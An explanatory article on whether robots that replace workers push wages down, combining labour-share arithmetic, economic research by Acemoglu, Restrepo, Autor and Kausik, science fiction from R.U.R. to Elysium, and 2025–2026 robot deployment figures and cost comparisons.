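# Robots that replace workers and what they do to wages, in science fiction and in practice

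## What a robot is and how it can change pay

Labour economists study whether robots that take over human work push wages down, a question that has also been a theme of science fiction since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). Robots have worked in factories for decades, where they weld car bodies, spray paint, drive screws and stack pallets. About five million of them now operate worldwide, according to the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026).

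Whether robots lower wages depends partly on what people mean by falling wages. Some mean that a month's pay buys less than it did. A welder may mean that welders' pay has fallen relative to engineers' pay, even if both can buy more than before. Others mean that a growing share of what the economy produces goes to the machines' owners. Economists measure each of these separately, and the measures can move in opposite directions.

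### Three measures of pay

The real wage is what a worker's pay can buy. Statisticians calculate it by adjusting money pay for changes in prices. In June 2026, South Korea's average monthly wage was 3.1% higher than a year earlier, but consumer prices had risen 3.2%, so the real wage fell 0.1%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's real wages fall for 3rd month in June* (2026). A machine that makes goods cheaper raises the real wage of everyone who buys them, even if their money pay stays the same.

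A relative wage is one group's pay compared with another's. It can fall while the real wage rises, and in Singapore in 2026 it did: Salim (2026), in *Real incomes in S'pore rise but at slower pace in 2026*, reported that the median income of full-time employed residents grew by 2.2% after inflation, and that of lower-wage workers by 1.3%. The lower-paid could buy more than the year before and had still slipped against the middle. (Nothing in the Korean or the Singaporean figures points to robots. They only show the measures at work.)

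The labour share is the part of total income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and patents, as profit, interest and rent. The US labour share fell to 52.8%, its lowest level, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

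All the series show labor's share of income falling, but their levels differ. A shopkeeper's income, for example, is part wage and part profit, and statisticians have to decide how to split it or whether to count it at all. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) counts only employees' pay, which it puts at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), the economists David Autor and B.N. Kausik put the US share at 67.8% in 1987 and 58.4% in 2019. Their 1987 figure is above the whole range that Barr gave for the postwar decades, so it makes little sense to compare levels across series.

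A fall in labour's share of income does not by itself show that robots are the cause. Autor and Kausik list five explanations that economists have offered for it: technology (which includes robots), globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change.

### How the average wage can rise while labour's share falls

The link between the labour share and the average wage is a piece of arithmetic:

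average wage = labour share × output per worker

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose each worker in an economy produces goods worth 100 a year and earns 70 on average. Half work in factories and earn 60, and the other half earn 80. Then firms bring in robots. Output per worker rises to 130, and the labour share falls from 70% to 60%. Prices stay the same, so all wages in the example are real wages.

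| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Labour share | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Average wage | 70 | 78 | +11% |
| Income of machine owners, per worker | 30 | 52 | +73% |
| Factory workers' wage | 60 | 62 | +3% |
| Other workers' wage | 80 | 94 | +17.5% |
| Factory wage relative to the other | 75% | 66% | −9 points |

Whether the robots lowered wages in this economy depends on which measure you use. The average worker is 11% better off, and even the factory workers can buy slightly more than before. But the factory workers have fallen well behind the others, and labour as a whole has lost a seventh of its share of income to the owners of the machines.

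The effect on the average wage depends on how much output grows. With a labour share of 60%, output per worker has to reach about 117 to keep the average wage at 70. If the robots had lifted output only to 110, the average wage would have dropped to 66. The average can also rise while many workers lose pay. If the factory workers had ended up at 56 and the others at 100, the average would still have been 78, but half the workforce would have been poorer than before the robots came.

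A technology that lowers the labour share, the fraction of output paid to workers, cuts wages directly but raises them indirectly by increasing output per worker. Autor and Kausik estimate that the indirect effect was larger in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they calculate reduced wage growth by about 6%.

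This result covers automation and capital of every kind, not robots in particular. It also concerns the average wage, so pay in a particular job, such as welding, could still fall. And it assumes a competitive economy. Autor and Kausik note that if labor's share of income fell because firms gained market power, output would not rise to make up for it, and the wage would fall.

### What counts as a robot

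In the wording used by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. An "actuated" mechanism has powered moving parts.

Most research on robots and wages concerns a narrower class, the industrial robot. ISO defines it as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", for use in industrial automation. *World Robotics 2025*, the IFR's statistical yearbook (Müller, 2025), explains these terms. A manipulator is a set of segments that turn or slide against each other, usually an arm. "Automatically controlled" means that it follows a program rather than a person's joystick commands. "Reprogrammable" means that its owner can change its motions without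 altering the hardware, and "multipurpose" means that the owner can adapt it to a different application, altering the hardware if necessary.

These conditions exclude many machines that also replace workers. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo point out in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that textile looms, cranes, elevators and conveyor belts are not robots, because each has a single purpose, cannot take on another task or needs a human operator. Müller's yearbook also leaves out remotely operated arms, automated storage systems and equipment that only loads one machine tool. A wheeled platform that carries goods around a warehouse is a service robot in these statistics. If somebody mounts an arm on it, only the arm counts as an industrial robot. Self-driving passenger cars, military machines and most drones appear in neither the industrial nor the service count, according to IFR's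 *World Robotics* (2025).

A study that relies on industrial robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics includes the welding arm that replaced a welder but not the storage system that replaced a warehouse clerk. Its findings on pay therefore apply to only part of automation.

Humanoid robots are the kind most people picture. IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) defines one as a robot with a human-like appearance, typically with two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, that can work in places built for people without anyone having to adapt them. Lawmakers have found the boundary hard to draw. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a commentary from a US think tank, warns that a loosely worded law can accidentally cover robot vacuum cleaners, or exempt a machine because it has wheels instead of legs. Humanoids hardly matter for wages yet, and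 there are too few of them for anyone to measure an effect on pay. Wang's *Humanoid robot production surges* (2026) reports that manufacturers built just over 20,000 in 2025, and that only about a tenth of those went into real-world use.

AI software that does office work, such as drafting letters or handling insurance claims, falls outside the definition because it has no moving parts. A firm can put a new program on a thousand desks in a day, whereas somebody has to build, deliver and install every robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite an estimate that about two-thirds of the cost of robots goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain them. Robots and office software also affect different workers, since robots mostly take over manual tasks and office software takes over clerical and written ones. Findings about robots may not carry over to software. Acemoglu and Restrepo found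 that robots lowered wages in the American areas most exposed to them, but found no such effect from other information technology. Most of the evidence on machines that replace workers concerns industrial robots, for which the IFR has figures going back to 1993, while the office software is much newer.

### How a robot changes the demand for labour

Economists who study automation look at tasks more than at jobs. A task is a single step of production, such as welding a seam or packing a box, that a firm can assign to either a worker or a machine. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a robot seldom does all of them. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots can do some of the tasks in each industry and people have to do the rest. As robotics improves, robots can do more of the tasks.

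Pay depends on how much employers want workers for the tasks people still do. An employer gains from hiring one more person as long as that person adds more to the firm's income than the wage costs. If a welder adds 300 a day to a car plant's income, the plant can afford to pay up to 300, and other plants that would gain as much will bid against it. The wage settles where employers want as many welders as there are people willing to weld.

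Suppose a robot can weld the same seams for 200 a day. No plant then has a reason to pay a person much more than 200 for that work. Whether welders' pay falls that far depends on what other work they can get. If other trades would hire them at 280, many will leave before their pay gets close to 200, and the robot will reduce the number of welding jobs more than it reduces pay. If they have nowhere else to go, the main effect will be lower pay.

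That is only the effect on the people whose task the robot takes. Across a whole economy there are five routes by which robots can alter pay:

- Displacement: demand for workers falls when machines take over tasks that people did.
- Productivity: automation makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and customers have money left over, and both raise the demand for workers in the tasks that remain.
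- New tasks: automation can create work that did not exist before and that people do better than machines, such as programming and repairing the robots.
- Bargaining: an employer who could buy a robot can hold out for lower pay, even if the robot never arrives.
- Ownership of the machines: whoever owns the robots receives the income they earn, so workers who hold shares in them can win back as dividends some of what they lose in wages.

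Unlike most other equipment, a robot displaces workers. A better drill makes the worker who holds it more productive, and employers will usually pay more for that worker's time, whereas a robot drills the hole without a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore treat robots differently from ordinary investment in machinery. In their model, robots can lower or raise wages on net, depending on whether displacement or the gain in productivity has the stronger effect.

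The robot industry is more confident. IFR's *The Impact of Robots* (2026), a position paper, describes displacement, productivity and new tasks in much the same way and concludes that robots have no negative net effect on overall wages. Because the IFR represents companies that make and sell robots, that claim needs checking against independent studies. The paper does concede that in industries such as car making and logistics, robots reduce demand for low-skilled workers and put downward pressure on wages. Both claims can be true, since wages can fall for particular groups even if the average wage does not.

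The position paper leaves out bargaining and who owns the machines, but Autor and Kausik do discuss ownership. They write that, in the best case, workers would invest part of their higher wages and so receive some of capital's growing share of income. They expect political trouble if workers own little of the capital, and compare this situation to that of mineral-rich countries, where a monarch or a few oligarchs often control the wealth and labour's share is typically low. Their counterexample is Norway, which puts its oil profits into a sovereign wealth fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens.

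## What science fiction says robots do to wages

Robot ownership was already an issue in *R.U.R.*, the play that gave robots their name. Karel Čapek wrote it in 1920, decades before any factory had a robot, and set it in a company with shareholders, a price list and a sales manager. Later writers imagined other ways machines might change pay. Most expected workers to lose, but they disagreed about how, and a few of their characters think low wages would do no harm.

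### R.U.R.: a worker for three-quarters of a cent an hour

"Robot" comes from *robota*, the Czech term for the forced labour that a serf owed his lord, as the Fortune essay *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) explains. In Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923, English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair), a factory on a remote island makes robots from artificial flesh, and visitors mistake them for people. The general manager, Harry Domin, says that the engineer who designed them, young Rossum, wanted the cheapest possible worker, so he left out everything that work does not require, including pleasure and a will of their own.

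In Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1921), Domin is speaking to Helena Glory, who has come on behalf of a league that wants to free the robots and pay them wages. The managers laugh, because robots like nothing and would have nothing to spend the money on. Busman, who runs the commercial side, then gives her the figures. Fifteen years ago a robot cost $10,000, and now it costs $150 (or $120 in David Wyllie's fuller translation). Running it costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food, and it replaces two and a half workmen. Prices are a third of what they were, and a pound of bread costs two cents. Factories have to buy robots or go under, and those that buy them dismiss their workers.

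Čapek never mentions what the dismissed workers used to earn, but his figures imply the most that anyone could earn by competing with a robot. If a robot does the work of 2.5 people for 0.75 cents an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than

0.75 ÷ 2.5 = 0.3 cents an hour.

A ten-hour day would bring in 3 cents, enough for a pound and a half of bread and nothing else.

Domin agrees that the workers of the world will lose their jobs. But within ten years, he says, robots will produce so much corn, cloth and everything else that goods will have practically no price and nobody will need a wage. Poverty will end, and people will live only to perfect themselves. Economists have since built a model to test this forecast.

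For anyone who still has to work for a living, that depends on prices falling faster than the cost of a robot. Busman bets that in five years everything will cost a tenth of what it does today. A worker competing with robots who still earned 3 cents a day could then buy fifteen pounds of bread. But robots eat too, so cheaper food makes them cheaper to run. If their cost also fell to a tenth, the worker's pay would fall to 0.3 cents a day and buy the same pound and a half as before.

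The second act takes place ten years later. By then American workers have risen up and smashed robots, their opponents have armed the robots against them, and governments have bought robots as soldiers. The abundance has also arrived. In a speech missing from the 1923 version, Alquist, the company's builder, tells Helena that nobody needs to work any more and that food practically reaches people's mouths by itself. He calls this paradise a curse. People have stopped having children, and both Alquist and the company's chief physiologist connect this with human labour having become unnecessary.

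So the forecast is right about unemployment and cheap goods but wrong about happiness. Čapek also shows why nobody stops the factory. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies, and manufacturers keep ordering. Alquist blames the shareholders' dividends. Busman blames demand, which he thinks controls output more than any manager does. When the robots surround the building, Busman goes out with half a billion in banknotes and cheques to buy them off, and dies on the electric fence. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he works with his hands. A year later, Alquist asks them whom their output is for. They have mined a billion tons of coal, nine million spindles are running day and night, and there is no room left for what they have made.

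Čapek thought of the play as a comedy, although critics have long read it as a warning against technology. He told the London Saturday Review that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands" and called this the comedy of science, according to John Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. With its talk of dividends, the play can also pass for a socialist tract, but Alisa Zhulina, a theatre scholar whom Alexander interviewed, calls Čapek "more a liberal than a communist". According to Seton Hill University's *RUR*, he replied to George Bernard Shaw and G.K. Chesterton, who had discussed the play in public, that he was more interested in men than in robots. In the same reply he gave no plain verdict on automation and sided with several of his characters. He thought Domin was right that technology frees people from hard labour, and Alquist was right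 that it demoralises them.

### Wiener's comparison with slave labour

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made the argument about competition in non-fiction. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and expected automatic factories soon. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he called the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour "must accept the economic conditions of slave labor".

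The owner of a slave or a machine pays a purchase price and upkeep but no wage. That cost sets a ceiling on what free workers can earn by doing the same work. The ceiling is 0.3 cents an hour in *R.U.R.* and was 200 a day in the welding robot example.

Wiener thought that industry would install the machines wherever a quick profit seemed likely, regardless of the later damage, and that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. He expected the new tools to be established within ten or twenty years, or less than five if the United States went to war with Russia, according to a news report of the time reposted by the blog Afflictor. By 1964, in *God & Golem, Inc.*, he considered unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

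Wiener's argument is sound for people who keep doing the machine's work, but workers have several ways to avoid the outcome he describes. He pointed to the main one himself in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he wrote that the key word was "competition" (the passage appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*). A bricklayer who moves to work that machines cannot do no longer competes with them.

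The ceiling also has to be low enough to reduce wages. The best robots in *R.U.R.* last about twenty years. If they work eight hours a day, the original price of $10,000 comes to about 17 cents an hour, and the later price of $150 to about a quarter of a cent. As its price falls over the decades, a machine that once did no harm to wages can ruin them. There also have to be enough machines, because while they are scarce, employers still need people for part of the work and may have to pay them well above the machine's cost.

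Writers still cite Wiener's comparison. The Society Pages, a sociology site, noted that it closely resembles the warnings of Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, two later writers on automation from Wiener's university, MIT. The technology site TechRadar recently ran it as a quote of the day.

### Player Piano: comfortable and unwanted

Wiener's book influenced the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, according to Brain Pickings (2018). Vonnegut had worked at General Electric, and he mentions Wiener by name in his first novel, *Player Piano* (1952). One character says that anybody who competes with slaves becomes a slave. Yet hardly anyone in the novel goes hungry, and most people live better than their parents did.

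The story is set in an America where engineers and managers run automatic factories. Years earlier, engineers had recorded the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes in his place. Tests decide who may study engineering. People who can't do any job better than a machine choose between the army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, a public works force that mends roads with far more men than necessary. The state makes sure they have a house, appliances, insurance and a pension.

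Real wages have risen, but the standing of most workers has collapsed. Wiener's ceiling does not hold down their pay, because the government sets it regardless of what their work is worth to an employer. They lack work that anybody needs. A foreign ruler on a state visit keeps calling the ordinary citizens slaves, and his American guide keeps correcting him.

The engineers keep their pay and status only as long as no machine can do their jobs. Bud Calhoun, a gifted inventor, builds a device that does his own work and loses his job. Near the end, rebels wreck the town's machines, and soon afterwards a crowd gathers happily around Calhoun as he repairs a broken drinks machine. Vonnegut apparently thought that people would miss the work more than they hated the machines. His engineers are also relevant to wages because somebody has to design and look after the robots, and the people who can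 will be well paid as long as there are few of them.

### Four other accounts of pay and ownership

In Frederik Pohl's short story *The Midas Plague* (1954), robots produce far more than people want, and the government gives every household a quota of goods that it must use up. The poor have the largest quotas, so they have to live in huge houses, eat too much and wear out clothes they don't like, while the rich are allowed small homes and simple meals. Morey Fry, a young husband who can't keep up with his quota, secretly has his household robots use up the goods for him. When the authorities find out, they adopt the idea.

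Nobody in the story has to worry about what his wages will buy. Pohl's joke is that somebody has to take everything mass production makes. His characters never try the obvious remedy of making less. A real firm that can't sell its goods will cut output long before it tries to force them on people, and any workers it still has will lose hours or jobs.

Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) begins with software instead of robots. A hamburger chain installs a program that tells staff each step of the job through headsets, down to which bin to empty. Since anyone can follow the instructions, every worker is easy to replace, and pay falls to the legal minimum. Employers' systems also share records, so a worker who quits or argues may not find another job. Robots come later, when machines can see well enough to do the steps themselves, and the unemployed end up in bare government dormitories.

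Halfway through, Brain moves his narrator to a settlement in Australia where the robots are just as capable and everyone lives well. The difference is that each resident owns an equal share of the robots and draws an equal weekly income from what they make. No other story here isolates the effect of ownership so clearly, although Brain does it by giving the Australians plenty of resources and no serious quarrels over how to use them.

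In Neill Blomkamp's film *Elysium* (2013), set in 2154, the rich have moved to a space station and left everyone else on a ruined Earth. Robots serve as police and servants, but people build them, including the hero, Max, who works on the assembly line. When a door jams, his supervisor tells him to climb into a radiation chamber and free it or lose his job, and he receives a fatal dose. A robot could presumably have gone in instead, so the film makes economic sense if losing a desperate worker costs less than losing a machine. Max obeys because many other people would take his place, so the pressure on his pay comes from unemployment in general. Homes on the station have machines that cure any disease in seconds, but people on Earth cannot use them.

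In Alex Rivera's film *Sleep Dealer* (2008), the United States has closed its border with Mexico, and Mexicans in Tijuana control robots on American building sites through a network that they plug into with sockets in their bodies. The robots still need human operators, but a builder in California can hire them at Tijuana wages. American building workers would lose from this, while Mexican workers might earn more than they could at home, though Rivera shows the shifts ruining their health.

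### Who cites the stories today

Most people who bring up *R.U.R.* now are thinking about extinction, and wages are not the main concern in any of the three articles cited here. In *More Than a Century Ago, He Saw AI*, Lessenberry (2026) remembered the play after an AI researcher warned that the technology could destroy mankind, and Independent Australia's *Killer robots turn technological utopia into deadly dystopia* uses it the same way. In Common Dreams' *It's Nothing New* (2026), a writer who once played the robot Radius in a college production uses the play to warn technology companies against chasing a techno-utopia without considering the consequences.

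Others use it to talk about employers. Serbia's president praised dancing robots in China because they don't ask for breaks, complain about working hours or want a weekend off. In *Roboti i ljudi* (2026), a columnist for the Serbian newspaper Danas quoted the praise and answered it with the origin of Čapek's word. Workers bargain over breaks, hours and weekends, and an employer who has a robot available can more easily refuse their demands.

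Alexander makes the fullest economic case. Tesla has begun producing its humanoid robot Optimus, and Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, counts Amazon among its customers. Alexander concedes that humanoids are still mostly for show, and that the automation now changing payrolls consists of wheeled robots, robotic arms and software. In the essay, Alexander warns of an economy that no longer needs to pay its people, and argues that this danger would be visible only when all companies' accounts are added together.

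The reasoning is that the wages one firm pays become other firms' sales. A warehouse that replaces its packers saves their wages, but the packers used to spend those wages in shops, and if every firm does the same, the shops lose their customers. The weak point in this reasoning is that the money the firms save can also be spent, whether it goes to shareholders as profit, to customers as lower prices, or to the makers of the robots. Total sales fall only if these people spend less of it than the packers did. That is plausible when they are already rich, but it does not follow from the dismissals alone.

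Alexander also cites the fall in American manufacturing employment from about 19.6 million in 1979 to about 11.5 million in 2010, but acknowledges that economists blame trade with China and rising productivity as well as automation. These figures count jobs and don't show what happened to pay.

James Pethokoukis, an American commentator who favours faster economic growth, finds the future in *Elysium* too gloomy. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Thinking machines won't need us. And that's OK*, describes the Hollywood version of the future, in which the owners of intelligent machines live in skyscrapers or off the planet and everybody else toils in a slum. He relies instead on a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo about an economy in which machines can do all productive work. Growth there would no longer depend on people, but Pethokoukis still calls it a story of abundance. Blomkamp's film also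 shows abundance, on the space station, so the two differ over how much of it reaches people who own nothing.

### What the stories leave out

Stories about robots and wages leave out prices more often than anything else. Čapek and Pohl put falling prices at the centre of their plots, but most other writers show people losing their pay while everything seems to cost what it did before. That makes automation look worse than it may be. If a robot halves the price of furniture, even a carpenter whose pay has dropped by a tenth can buy more furniture than before.

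New kinds of work are almost as rare. The people in these stories are managers, engineers, guards or unemployed, and few of them do a job that didn't exist when the story was written. Rivera's remote builders are an exception. A novelist in 1952 could not have known what a web designer was, but leaving out new jobs always makes the outlook for wages worse, because displaced workers have nowhere to go and Wiener's ceiling applies to everybody.

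Readers of science fiction seldom learn what a robot costs, except in *R.U.R.* Real employers have to pay for a robot, its installation and its repairs, and may find that a person is cheaper. When robots appear to be free, as they do in most stories, it seems obvious that any employer would prefer them.

Science fiction also tends to leave out the pace of change. Vonnegut's factories are already automatic when his novel begins. Čapek skips the ten years between his first and second acts, during which people all over the world stop working. If a trade disappears over forty years, workers can retire from it and their children can enter another. If it disappears in five, far more workers will compete for the same few jobs at once, and pay will fall further.

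### Five claims to test

Taken as economics, the stories and Wiener's book contain five claims about robots and pay:

1. **Pay sinks towards the cost of running a robot.** This is Wiener's argument, and Busman's figures in *R.U.R.* put a number on it. It requires robots that are cheap and plentiful, and workers who can't move to tasks that robots do badly.

2. **Goods become so cheap that low pay does not matter.** Domin predicts this, and Pohl makes a comedy of it. Prices would have to fall faster than pay, and they would have to fall for the things that take up most of a worker's budget. Cheap cloth is little help with the rent.

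3. **The owners take the gains.** Alquist accuses the shareholders of this, and Brain and Blomkamp build whole societies on it. In the statistics it would appear as a falling labour share, though wages can rise at the same time.

4. **Unpaid workers cannot buy what the robots make.** Alexander's essay rests on this, and it is the point of Alquist's question to the robots about their coal. It sits badly with the claim about cheap goods, because people with very little money can still buy things that cost almost nothing.

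5. **The work left to people is poor or invented.** Vonnegut's road gangs have invented work, and Max on his assembly line has poor work. Wage figures can test only part of this, since the men in the road gangs are comfortably off and miserable.

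## Where robots are in use and when they are cheaper than a worker

Robots can pull pay down towards their own running cost, as Wiener expected, only where they are plentiful and cheaper than people. Alexander recounts that the first industrial robot started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it pulled hot castings from a press. By 2025 factories were using five million robots, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most of them are in a handful of countries and three industries, partly because many firms that could buy a robot would find a person cheaper.

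### Five million robots in a few industries

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China took 59% of them.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

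The number in use grew by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones that had gone out of service, which takes no further work from people. The IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

China also has the most robots in use. At the end of 2024 it had 43.5% of the world's total, followed by Japan with 9.7%, the United States and South Korea with 8.4% each, and Germany with 6.0%, according to the IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

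Worldwide, electronics makers installed 128,899 robots in 2024, the car industry 126,088, and metal and machinery firms 88,777, according to the IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). Those three industries installed 63% of the total, while food producers installed about 4%. The same three led in China in 2025. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese electronics makers installed 96,400 robots, and that installations rose by 38% in the car industry and 44% in metal and machinery. According to the IFR's preliminary count for the United States, the car industry installed 13,500 robots in 2025, and the food, electronics, and metal and machinery industries each installed about 3,000.

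An American car worker is therefore far more likely than a baker to compete with a robot. Most people in rich countries work outside manufacturing, in sectors where industrial robots are rare.

Researchers often compare places by robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has 1,066, or about one robot for every nine manufacturing employees. Singapore has 873, Germany 469 and the world 152, according to a November release in the IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). The release calls 152 a new peak, but the previous yearbook gave a world figure of 177 for 2024 and ranked China third with 567. The number of robots has since risen, so the IFR has presumably raised its estimate of manufacturing employment. Wage studies that use robot density depend on that estimate as much as on the robot count.

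### Amazon's robots on wheels

The five million do not include most warehouse robots. Manufacturers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, according to the IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). That figure is too low because it covers only the 238 service robot suppliers in the IFR's sample.

Amazon, the best-known user, announced in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Most of its machines are low wheeled platforms that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, who picks out the goods. Fixed arms sort and stack parcels. The platforms have taken over the walking that pickers used to do, so Amazon can send out more parcels per worker, but people still do much of the picking. Whether Amazon employs fewer people as a result depends on how much its parcel volume grows.

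### What humanoids do at work

Counts of humanoid robots differ widely. Wang gives a figure of just over 20,000 built in 2025. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted about 18,500 shipped. The IFR puts sales at about 7,000, but it counts only robots taller than 140 cm meant for commercial and professional work, which excludes those for research and entertainment.

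IDC estimates that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Chinese manufacturers built about 95% of them. About 70% of all shipments went to research laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. The other 30%, or some 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, compared with about 16%, or about 3,000 robots, in all of 2025. If the IFR's forecast holds, factories installed more than 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same six months.

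Agility Robotics has the longest record of paid work. Its robot Digit carries plastic bins called totes and has been in commercial use for nearly three years. Besides Amazon, Agility's customers include the car parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian factories and the logistics company GXO. Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution centre. Agility reported that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy. If the other 2% were mishandled, someone had to correct about 500 totes.

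Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and claims more than $300 million in committed orders over several years, according to Alexander. Some of its customers are still testing whether the robot is useful to them, in trials that cost about $500,000 each. At a labour cost of $25 an hour, that would pay for ten full-time workers for a year. Firms must be paying for what they learn from the trial, since they could get the totes moved for much less.

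BMW has so far used humanoid robots only in trials. Figure AI's robots spent 11 months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about three for each of the more than 30,000 cars they helped to build. Figure has since retired them, and BMW is now testing another humanoid, Hexagon's Aeon, in Leipzig. BMW says its aim is "to relieve employees and further improve working conditions", according to King (2026), in *BMW Wants To Replace Factory Workers With Human-Shaped Robots*, who adds that the robots are less autonomous than people might assume. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) reports that experts doubt humanoids in car plants will bring the efficiency gains their supporters promise.

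Hyundai is at an earlier stage. It controls Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and announced in January 2026 that Atlas would start sorting parts at its car plant in Georgia in 2028. Boston Dynamics has shelved a plan to sell shares on the stock market, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026).

Tesla has the most ambitious production plans. It began building its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a production line in Fremont, California, in late 2026. Chief executive Elon Musk told investors that production would take at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week and that sales to other companies should start around the end of 2027. At that rate Tesla would build about a million robots a year, well above the number of industrial robots that factories worldwide now install annually. IDC forecasts just over 750,000 humanoid robots a year from all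 makers combined by 2030.

The consultancy Gartner is much more cautious, predicting that through 2028 fewer than 100 companies will get humanoids past the experimental stage and fewer than 20 will use them in production in manufacturing or supply chains. IDC and Gartner could both be right if a few companies buy many humanoids, or if most humanoids keep going to laboratories and showrooms.

### When a robot is cheaper than a worker

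In a model such as Acemoglu and Restrepo's, a firm compares what a given amount of work costs when a robot does it and when a person does it. The difference, as a share of the worker's cost, is the cost saving:

cost saving = 1 − (robot rental cost ÷ robot productivity) ÷ (wage ÷ worker productivity)

The rental cost is what an hour of the robot's time costs the firm. A firm that owns its robots also has this cost, because it ties up money in them and they wear out and need maintenance. Among American users of transport robots, renting has overtaken buying, according to the IFR. Productivity is how much of the task the robot or the worker completes in an hour. The robot is cheaper if the cost saving is above zero.

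Take an invented example. A robot costs $150,000, including installation, and lasts ten years. The firm borrows the money at 8% interest and repays it in equal yearly instalments:

150,000 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻¹⁰) ≈ $22,350 a year.

Upkeep costs another $10,000, so the robot costs about $32,350 a year, whether it runs all night or stands idle.

Suppose a robot costs about $32,000 a year and works at half a worker's speed. In a factory with two shifts, it runs for 4,000 hours a year and does what a person would do in 2,000, so the firm pays about $16 for each hour of human work the robot replaces. In a factory with one shift, it runs for 2,000 hours and replaces 1,000 hours of human work, at about $32 each. If a worker costs $25 an hour, including the employer's contributions, only the two-shift factory buys the robot.

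Other changes can also tip the decision:

| Factory and robot | Cost per worker-hour replaced | Cost saving against $25 |
|---|---|---|
| Two shifts | $16.18 | 35% |
| One shift | $32.35 | −29% |
| One shift, interest at 4% | $28.49 | −14% |
| One shift, robot at 80% of a worker's speed | $20.22 | 19% |
| One shift, robot at half the price | $21.18 | 15% |

Even with an interest-free loan, the robot in the one-shift factory would cost $25 per worker-hour, the same as the worker. A robot's speed and hours of use affect its cost per worker-hour more than the interest rate does, which helps to explain why robots are concentrated in a few industries. A car plant makes the same weld thousands of times a day, often on more than one shift. A small furniture workshop may need forty different cuts in a morning, and its robot would be idle for much of the day until somebody set it up for the next cut.

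The formula also leaves out some of the risk. A firm that loses its orders can cut its workers' hours or dismiss them, but it still has to pay off the robot. Cautious owners may therefore want a saving well above zero before they buy.

These figures also imply Wiener's ceiling on pay. To stay cheaper than the robot, a worker in the two-shift factory could cost the employer no more than about $16 an hour. In the one-shift factory the ceiling is $32, which is more than workers already cost, so the robot puts no pressure on their pay.

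Humanoids look cheap by comparison. Forbes calculated an average price of about $29,600 for those shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Sellers. If such a robot lasted three years and needed $10,000 of upkeep a year, it would cost about $21,500 a year at 8% interest. On a single shift, it would match the cost of a $25-an-hour worker if it worked at 43% of the worker's speed. At a fifth of the worker's speed, it would cost $54 to do what the worker does in an hour. The IFR lists high training and maintenance costs among the obstacles to humanoids, along with the lack of a strong business case in industry. If the IFR is right, a lower price alone will not lead factories to buy many of them.

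### When a person operates the robot from elsewhere

According to the IFR, most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require "human teleoperation", in which a person controls the robot from a distance. The IFR does not report where the operators work or what they earn, so it is unclear whether they are paid less than workers on site. But the arrangement resembles the building sites in *Sleep Dealer*, and it means a buyer must consider the cost of the operator as well as the robot.

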